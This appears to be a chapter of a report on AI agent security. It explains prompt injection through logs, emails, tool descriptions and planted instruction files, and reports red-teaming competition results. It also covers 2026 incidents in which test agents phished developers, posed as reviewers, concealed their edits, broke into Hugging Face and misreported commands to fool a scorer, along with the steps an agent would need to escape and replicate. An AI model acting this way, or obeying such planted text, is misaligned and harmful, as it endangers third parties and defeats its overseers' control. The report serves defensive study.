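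## Agents taken over by outsiders

Attackers can write part of the logs that a defensive AI agent reads when it monitors a network. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security firm Check Point describes a company whose AI agents searched its logs for signs of an attack. Intruders used the free text in website requests to tell the agents to stop recording traffic from one address for ten minutes. The agents did so, and a later message told them to resume normal work. Merveille did not name the company, and his firm sells security products, so this is only an anecdote. But participants in public competitions have produced the same kind of failure tens of thousands of times.

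The intruders could take over the agents just by writing something the agents would read, without finding a flaw in the software or stealing a password.

### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

Gilles Walbrou of the security firm DataDome, also speaking to Clubic, compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this attack by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately. The database then treats the contents as data, even if they include commands.

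The software around a language model generally has to combine trusted instructions and outside data into a single input, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute NIST, explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. In the invoice task, the input is one long text containing the vendor's rules, the clerk's request, the ledger results and the customer's email. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give more weight to some parts than to others. The trained model only tends to do this, and no software enforces it. Attackers have succeeded by imitating the markers or by adding a passage that looks like the model's own reasoning.

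Developers can't simply train the model to ignore every instruction it finds in data, because acting on those instructions is often part of the job. If a customer writes "please send future invoices to our new office", the clerk would want the agent to handle the request. Whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it, what the clerk wanted and what could go wrong, and no general rule covers all of that.

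Filters that discard suspicious material can also make an agent less useful. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test of one such filter, PromptGuard, which throws out any email or document it flags. PromptGuard blocked most attacks of one type, but the agent using it completed only 16.19% of its users' real tasks because the filter had removed information it needed. Security researcher Bruce Schneier concludes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

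### The confused deputy

Suppose a firm's AI agent can open the firm's ledger and a customer can't. If the customer sends an email that gets the agent to forward the ledger, the customer has used a privilege nobody granted them. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, which is a trusted program with wide privileges that acts for someone who has few.

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners describe a hypothetical organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save effort, staff give the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contract files, and review that access only once, when they deploy the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output without checking it.

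An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses. The agencies don't specify the tool, but suppose it looks up delivery dates and can't touch money or contracts. The agent reads the tool's results, so the attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The attacker has gained all of the agent's privileges through a tool that nobody thought needed protection.

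The logs show the procurement agent approving a payment with valid credentials, as it does every day. Monitoring software that looks for strange logins or unknown programs does not flag the payment. To find the cause, investigators would need a record of what the agent read just before it approved the payment.

Limiting the agent's privileges would change the outcome most. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that could read delivery dates and draft orders, but not approve them, would let an attacker produce only misleading drafts. Something still has to make the payments, so the agencies suggest dividing the work between agents that read and agents that act. Even then, an attacker can misuse the privileges a task requires. The invoice agent must be able to email customers, so a hijacker could use it to send them false bank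 details.

Checking an agent's privileges at every call would also help. If the system checks them only at start-up, the agent keeps its access even after staff discover the compromised tool and change the rules. With a check at each call, the new rules apply immediately. But a check that confirms only that the procurement agent may approve payments will let the attacker's payment through. It also has to confirm that the supplier is on the approved list, that an order exists, and that the amounts match.

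If payments need a person's approval, the attacker also has to fool that person, which may not be hard. The attacker could have the agent change the bank account in a supplier's contract and then wait for a genuine invoice. The approver would see a familiar name and a plausible amount. Changes to payment details therefore need approval as well, and the approval screen should take its data from records that the agent can't edit. The agencies add that designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, since a hijacked agent could otherwise decide that none do.

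### Five groups of risk

The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five groups, each with an invented example.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker uses its identity | The procurement agent |
| Design and configuration | Staff connect components without vetting them, check permissions only at start-up, or separate systems poorly | An attacker compromises a scheduling component in a customer-support system, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
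| Behaviour | An agent acts in a way its owner did not intend | A malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both |
| Structure | Links between agents and tools spread a fault | Overloaded agents accept one another's invented results, and one of them then picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an outcome | Several agents handle a payment in stages, and no single log shows where the error began |

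The groups overlap. The support system, for instance, also had excessive privileges, and the links between its agents let the attacker move from one to another. The list is therefore more useful for checking a planned system than for classifying incidents. The behaviour group also includes agents that go wrong without any attacker.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs doing at all. This advice is much more cautious than current practice, since the agencies write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

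The label "low-risk" is hard to apply. The tool in the procurement example was low-risk until somebody connected it to a powerful agent. A firm would do better to judge a task by the worst thing the agent could do with its credentials. By that test, even sending invoice reminders is high-risk if the agent uses the clerk's full login.

### Poisoned tools and packages

Developers rarely write all of an agent's tools themselves. They install packages from public collections and connect to tools that other people run, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. An attacker can hide malicious code in a package or put malicious instructions in a tool's description or results. A scan for malicious code may miss those instructions.

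In March 2026 attackers put malicious code in a trusted package, LiteLLM. This free software lets a program reach models from many developers through one interface, so it often holds the API keys for all of them. The attackers published two tampered releases that collected credentials from the machines that installed them. The code ran with the privileges of whatever program loaded it, so the attackers did not have to deceive a model.

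The security firm Ox Security, which sells software that checks components, looked for both kinds of poisoning in 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 22% of the MCP servers that Ox Security flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, while 16% ran code on installation or loading. For agent skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular job, the figures were 26% and 0%. These are shares of the flagged components, so they don't measure how likely a randomly chosen tool is to be dangerous.

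MCP tools are harder for users to check than ordinary software packages. Ox Security could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. Two-thirds of the servers ran on the publisher's own computers, where users can't verify the code and may not notice when it changes. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions. They also recommend writing tool descriptions in a standard, neutral format, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

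An agent can receive malicious instructions even if no one chooses to install anything. Coding agents look for instruction files in their working folder and follow them. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the firm Forever Security found such a file in a customer's downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes. The file contained instructions to install malware and send out login tokens. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage and reproduced it with both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. The firm could not establish how the file got there. Because the agents were working as designed, their makers had no bug to fix, and the firm's main advice was not to start an agent in a folder that websites can write to.

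### How a takeover spreads between agents

Suppose a firm's accounts department runs three agents: one reads customers' emails, one coordinates the work, and one makes refunds. A hidden instruction in an email takes over the reading agent, which reports that the customer is owed a refund and that a manager has approved it. The coordinator treats the report as reliable because it comes from another of the firm's agents, and passes the request on. The refund agent has never seen the email and receives only a request from inside the firm.

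Some of the standard precautions don't stop this. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents prove their identity to one another with cryptographic keys. This prevents an outsider from impersonating the reading agent, but it doesn't help when the reading agent itself is hijacked, because that agent has a genuine key. To stop the attack, the refund agent would have to treat the coordinator's message as an unproven claim and look for the manager's approval in the firm's own records.

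A takeover can also outlast the email that caused it if the agent that reads the email saves the false approval in a long-term memory that other agents search. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of path, in which hostile text first affects an agent's reasoning, then its memory, and later its use of a privileged tool.

It is unclear how often takeovers spread in practice, and the threat is so far supported more by reasoning than by measurement. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had carried out attacks and released their materials. Most of the 22 tested a single agent, with less coverage of complex groups of agents, long-running tasks and persistent attacks. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that better tests may exist outside their sample.

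Using a second agent to check the first may help less than it seems to, because models share weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which near-identical versions of one attack worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. If both agents run on the same model, an email that hijacks one may well hijack the other.

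### What hijacking tests have found

In January 2025, CAISI published one of the first government tests of whether outsiders can take over an agent. It used AgentDojo, a free test system from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a chat system and a bank. In each test, an agent working on a legitimate task came across material containing an attack, which succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting known attacks.

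The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks for this model. On tasks they had held back, the best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's system. A test using old attacks therefore doesn't reliably show how well a model will resist an attacker who studies it.

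*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants tried about 1.8 million times to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Participants could make several attempts in one session. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

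The follow-up competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, was harder to win because an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any trace of it in the agent's final answer to the user. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails. A successful attack made the agent mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user saw what looked like an ordinary list. Reading an agent's final answer is therefore a poor way to supervise it, and few people read the full log, which would show what happened.

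The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate, and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers didn't run out of ideas. More capable models weren't reliably safer, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that comparing models' resistance to attack can help users choose one.

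These rates probably overstate the danger in one respect, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while real attackers usually have to guess. But the rates also average over all participants, which understates the danger from the few skilled ones who had a disproportionate share of the successes. The lower rates in the second competition aren't clear evidence of progress, because it had different models and scenarios, counted success per attempt, and required attackers to hide what they had done.

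Results from July 2026 are better evidence of progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test with 1,130 attacks that Anthropic chose from a later Gray Swan competition because they worked on several models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates were 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, using known attacks, and CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows how much new attacks can change the result. The improvement from one Claude model to the next is still credible, because both faced the same attacks.

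Attack success rates also depend heavily on where an agent works and on its safeguards. According to VentureBeat, 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 as a coding agent succeeded, and 2.09% did with Anthropic's extra safeguards. In a web browser, the rate without safeguards was about 31%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the browser rate for Opus 5 fell to zero across 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real websites, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

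Developers improve these scores partly by training models on successful attacks, but training on more attacks doesn't always help. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. In the worst case, new attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the first copy and 11 of 40 against the second. The first tool had probably found many rewordings of the same few tricks. The test was small, but it suggests that a vendor's claim to have tested its agent against thousands of attacks is weak evidence of security unless the attacks differ.

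### Why a low success rate per attempt still matters

An attacker who fails can usually try again, and an email costs almost nothing to send. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

(1 − p) is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n attempts fail. The table applies the formula to three single-attempt success rates from the tests above.

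| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 3.1% | 27% | 96% | nearly 100% |

The formula overstates the chance that an attacker who keeps trying the same agent will succeed, because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from another Gray Swan test of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. In CAISI's test, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate over five tasks from 57% to 80%, while the formula predicts almost 100%. The formula fails because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If half of all agents always fell for an attack and the other half never did, the average success rate would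 be 50%, but a thousand attempts on a resistant agent would still fail.

The correction helps less when an attacker doesn't care which agent they take over. If 10,000 agents read the same poisoned web page and the success rate is 0.2%, the attacker can expect to take over about 20 of them, whether or not the attempts are independent. Anthropic similarly says that one piece of hidden text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker having to pick a victim.

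Defenders can lower both numbers in the formula. Better models and filters reduce p. Blocking a sender after the first suspicious message and keeping agents away from material they don't need both reduce n. But neither number will reach zero for an agent that has to read messages from strangers, so defenders also have to limit the damage from a successful attack. According to a NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026), some organisations have begun to apply least privilege to their agents for this purpose.

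Anthropic considers an agent especially dangerous if it can both read private data and take actions for its user, because a hijacker can then send the data out. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. For the invoice task, one agent with no other privileges could read each customer's letters and answer only "disputed" or "not disputed". Ordinary software would reject any other reply, and a second agent, which never sees the letters, would send the reminders. A hidden instruction could still cause one customer to get a reminder by mistake or miss one they should have received, but it couldn't reach the ledger or the bank details. The system would be less flexible, since a person would have to reply to a customer who asked for a payment plan.

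## Agents that exceed their instructions

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user outside the permitted booking period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued a notice about the case, which it linked to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

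Specification gaming is possible because people ask for a result without stating most of the limits on how to reach it. The gym member wanted a place in a class and probably never thought to forbid changes to the booking system. As long as the ordinary booking page works, an agent can satisfy both the request and the unstated limits. If the page rejects the booking, the agent has to give up or try something else, and its access determines what else it can try. An agent that can change the booking system can get the class, but doing so harms someone who never agreed to deal with the agent.

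Training can make a model more likely to look for such routes. In reinforcement learning, software scores each attempt at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If a shortcut earns a high score, the model becomes more likely to take it again. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent from about ten years ago that learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. That agent could do no harm outside its game, but several agents that AI developers and a government institute tested in July 2026 could reach the internet.

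### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including whether attackers could misuse them. In July it was comparing two cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it measures attack skills. It did 122 runs across seven models, with each agent working alone on a task such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do.

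Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The most serious sequence began when Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words connected with its task and found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise, according to extracts from AISI's technical report that Willison published. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people install. It proposed a change to the project containing malicious code, and used a second account to pose as a person who had reviewed the change. It also emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names, and hid instructions in a bug report for any coding agent that might read it.

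Another GitHub user then warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied this and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It waited a few minutes after its denial before posting an endorsement from the second account, so that the two would look independent. The sequence lasted about a day and a half.

The agent's targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test. A maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent was briefly able to access. AISI has found no real-world harm, and none of its agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

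AISI's staff discovered the activity on 28 July, when a general security alarm flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour. By then, the unsanctioned actions had gone on for up to three days, because AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the test. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

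### Rates for each model

AISI's counts are enough to estimate how often each model went out of bounds. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's out-of-bounds actions occurred in one run, so the other nine runs used Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

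The intervals, which use Wilson's method for small counts, give the range of underlying rates that fit each result reasonably well. They are calculated as if every run were independent. On that assumption, two models with the same underlying rate would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time, so Mythos 5 looks clearly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used this material. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agents shared credentials and one wrote rules for the others, including a request to share any solutions they found.

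An agent that finds a ready-made account with instructions is probably more likely to go out of bounds than one that finds nothing, so the nine Mythos 5 runs may reflect a few original decisions and several imitations. Linked runs give less information than separate ones. If the runs had come in groups of three that always ended the same way, for example, 43 runs would give about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the interval for Mythos 5 would widen to roughly 8% to 48%. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so the true uncertainty could be greater still.

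The other five models had no incidents, but this is only weak reassurance because each had about nine runs. A model that goes out of bounds in one run out of ten would still have a 39% chance of getting through nine runs without an incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Unlike AISI, which had chosen to connect its agents to the internet, OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline. It was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a given vulnerability and submit a hidden code as proof. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both ran with reduced safeguards.

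OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared a message board, which they had improvised inside an internal service for downloading software. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that might help the others. For the investigation, two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

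The agents also found a way onto the internet. On 10 July, one of them posted working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. The next day, agents used stolen access and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's production servers. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of part of the infrastructure. They also took a private file from a Hugging Face user's account and used a machine rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

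Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July, before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the intrusion to its model only on 20 July, the day after an alarm about its own network.

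Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier chances OpenAI had to stop the agents. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent use an earlier message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the board. The on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later, heavy agent activity crashed the download service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day. The people leading the response had not understood that agents were communicating.

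The published accounts differ on what the agents were trying to get. OpenAI emphasises attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online, and Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many agents already had the code they needed to hand in, but they had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they got the code.

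OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. These agents could have passed without breaking into Hugging Face, so the intrusion gained them nothing. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the attack better, since agents that already had the answer had little reason to steal it. OpenAI's account also describes the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

The independent investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts, although they describe those agents as often unreliable. The investigators could not query the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

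In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had also made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases Wijk and colleagues noticed were small trials, and in the reasoning they saw, the agents planned to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. Even so, a firm that reviews its agents' actions afterward needs logs that the agents can't alter.

### Accidents in other tests

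Anthropic and Meta also found that their tests had affected outside organisations. According to The Record, Anthropic's models compromised three real organisations because the company had unintentionally left internet access open. One agent uploaded malware to PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, mistakenly treating this as within its limits. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that a testing error at Meta gave a model internet access, and that the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

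Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's agents got out of a closed environment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs by accident, and AISI connected its agents on purpose. He thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. This describes AISI's case well but OpenAI's less well, because a monitoring tool there worked on 27 June and the responders let the run continue.

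The incidents are unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, although Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected the companies of trying to show off powerful models. Hugging Face had reported an unknown intruder to the police before OpenAI came forward, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes. AISI is a government body and has no model to sell. METR had also already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

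### Why the agents went out of bounds

Faulty tests explain part of the behaviour. In a number of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt made the agent believe it could not solve the task within the rules. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Tasks that seem impossible make agents more likely to break the rules, but some of AISI's agents broke them even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

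Missing instructions may also have contributed. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed such rules. Alignment training teaches models to behave as their developers intend. Clear rules might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but probably not all, since many of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then returned to its goal. Another stopped because it had no permission to run code on a real company's systems, and a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

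That exchange also suggests that agents influence one another. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% quickly joined in. In their reasoning, the agents often mentioned helping their peers. At least one agent judged the activity to be malicious and took no part.

The strongest evidence is for persistence in pursuing a goal. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that the agents using the most reasoning effort drove the incident. A training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced attempts to probe off-limits systems, which became more common during the run. The model may have learned in training to do what it later did in the test.

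Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, warned in Scientific American that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind these incidents. She pointed out that the AI systems hacked after testers asked them to. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, was more concerned that agents repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when those looked useful. Companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this, and he takes their failure as a sign that the problem is hard.

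Mitchell's point explains the agents' choice of methods in the hacking tasks set by AISI and OpenAI, but it doesn't explain an episode on 8 May that OpenAI describes. During training, an agent was given an ordinary office task, completing a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It couldn't open the files because it had no internet access. Although nobody had asked it to hack anything, it tried to break into the internal download service to reach them, and failed.

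Agents may also have exceeded their instructions because they believed their surroundings were fictional. Mythos 5 apparently mistook a real project for part of its cyber range. AISI can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. The Record reports that a smaller model, which Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, at one point stopped and wrote that it would not assist with social engineering. AISI took the refusal as evidence that the reasoning was deceptive. This is weak evidence that the agent knew its actions were real, because an agent that thought it was playing an attacker in an exercise would have produced much the same reasoning.

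OpenAI's agents are less likely to have believed they were in a fictional scenario, because their reasoning mentions real infrastructure and a third party. Even when an agent does believe this, it is no safer, because an agent that can't tell a test from the real world may treat real people as part of a test.

### From tests to ordinary use

The July incidents show that current models can take such actions without being asked, but not how often agents will do so in ordinary use. The testers had switched off filters that protect released products, the tasks called for hacking, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model in its incident. By OpenAI's own assessment, the safeguards in its released products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe.

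Small tests can't measure rare behaviour, which still matters when a product has millions of users. To show with 95% confidence that agents go out of bounds less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without any cases. AISI has begun scanning about 40,000 past test samples for similar behaviour, according to The Record. That sample is large enough, but AISI used tighter network controls in its other kinds of test, so agents in those tests had fewer opportunities to go out of bounds.

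Testers can measure the behaviour in a closed simulation without exposing outsiders to it, but the results can be misleading. An agent that recognises a simulation may act more freely than it would on a real network. If testers count completed attacks, a more skilled model will score higher than a less skilled one that attempts attacks equally often.

Evidence from ordinary use consists mostly of individual cases. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. The agent decided it was most efficient to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. In both this case and the gym booking, an agent doing an everyday job had enough access to do something drastic.

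These everyday cases don't show how often agents exceed their instructions, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended well or how many unsanctioned actions went unnoticed. Users who got what they wanted, like the gym member who got the class, have little reason to look for such actions. The person who lost a place on the waiting list couldn't see what the agent did. The tests show how far a capable agent can go, and the everyday cases show that agents exceed their instructions even without the unusual test conditions. Neither shows how often an office agent would break into another organisation.

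### Containing an agent

AISI no longer grants internet access by default in its cyber tests, and staff must now justify it in each case. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action during a test, and extra checks that a task can be solved within the rules.

OpenAI's experience shows that an alert is of little use if the person who receives it doesn't recognise the danger or won't stop the run. Its staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but treated the June alert as a problem with one test. A firm that runs agents could choose beforehand which events always stop a run, such as an agent creating an administrator account or contacting an agent it has no reason to work with. The on-call person would then not have to decide whether a possible intrusion justifies losing the results.

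Agents also need an acceptable way to fail. If the scoring system gives no credit for reporting that a task is impossible, training encourages the agent to keep trying. In everyday use, a clerk who tells an agent to find a missing invoice should also make clear that "I couldn't find it" is a good answer, though this doesn't replace limits on the agent's access.

Those limits have to cover every approved connection. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but let its agents use a download service that was online, and the agents used it to exchange messages and to get out to the internet. Operators also have to clean up after an incident. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

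Organisations that don't use agents still have to defend themselves against agents run by others. ASD advises online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities, since agents may find and exploit them quickly. In the gym's case, the booking system could have enforced its rules and rejected the change, whatever the assistant tried.

Safeguards on commercial models can hinder defenders during an attack. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading models, their filters blocked the work because it involved malware, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company then turned to GLM, an open-weight model. For a time, the filters hindered only Hugging Face, because the attacking agents had been running without the cyber classifiers OpenAI applies to its released models.

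### Self-replication

All of these measures depend on the operator being able to switch the agent off. The operator might not be able to do so if the agent replicated itself, that is, copied its model and the software around it to a machine the operator doesn't control and kept running there. To do this, the agent would have to leave its sandbox, obtain credentials or money, find a computer powerful enough to run the model, copy the model's parameters, start the copy, and keep it running after people noticed.

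OpenAI's agents completed several of these steps in July. They got out of their sandbox, collected credentials and ran programs on other organisations' machines. They also created accounts to keep their access, and OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts during its response.

The published accounts describe agents that ran on OpenAI's computers and controlled outside machines from there, not a model that had moved to those machines. Activity on the message board dropped when many runs ended on 12 July, and OpenAI could shut down the remaining work and block access to the model's parameters. Messages, tools and keys outlasted individual runs, so a new agent could continue where an earlier one had stopped. The attack could persist without any agent copying itself, as long as OpenAI kept starting new runs.

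In June, a month before the attack, Bollinger and colleagues judged that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities needed to escape and acquire resources unaided, but that the gap was narrowing rapidly. The July attack narrowed it further, especially for escape. It did not demonstrate the later steps of moving a leading model's parameters to an outside machine, securing enough computing power to run them, and surviving a determined effort to shut the copy down.

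An agent that runs on an open-weight model would find it easier to copy itself, but it would still need suitable hardware and a way to pay for it or steal access. Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable way to find an escaped agent is to look at traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. A copy running entirely on privately owned computers would produce much less of that traffic.

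## From test scores to expected damage

A cyber range measures how far an agent can carry an attack through a simulated network. AISI built one called The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and must gain control of all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

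Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be due to chance, so the average number of steps is a better measure of progress. By summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

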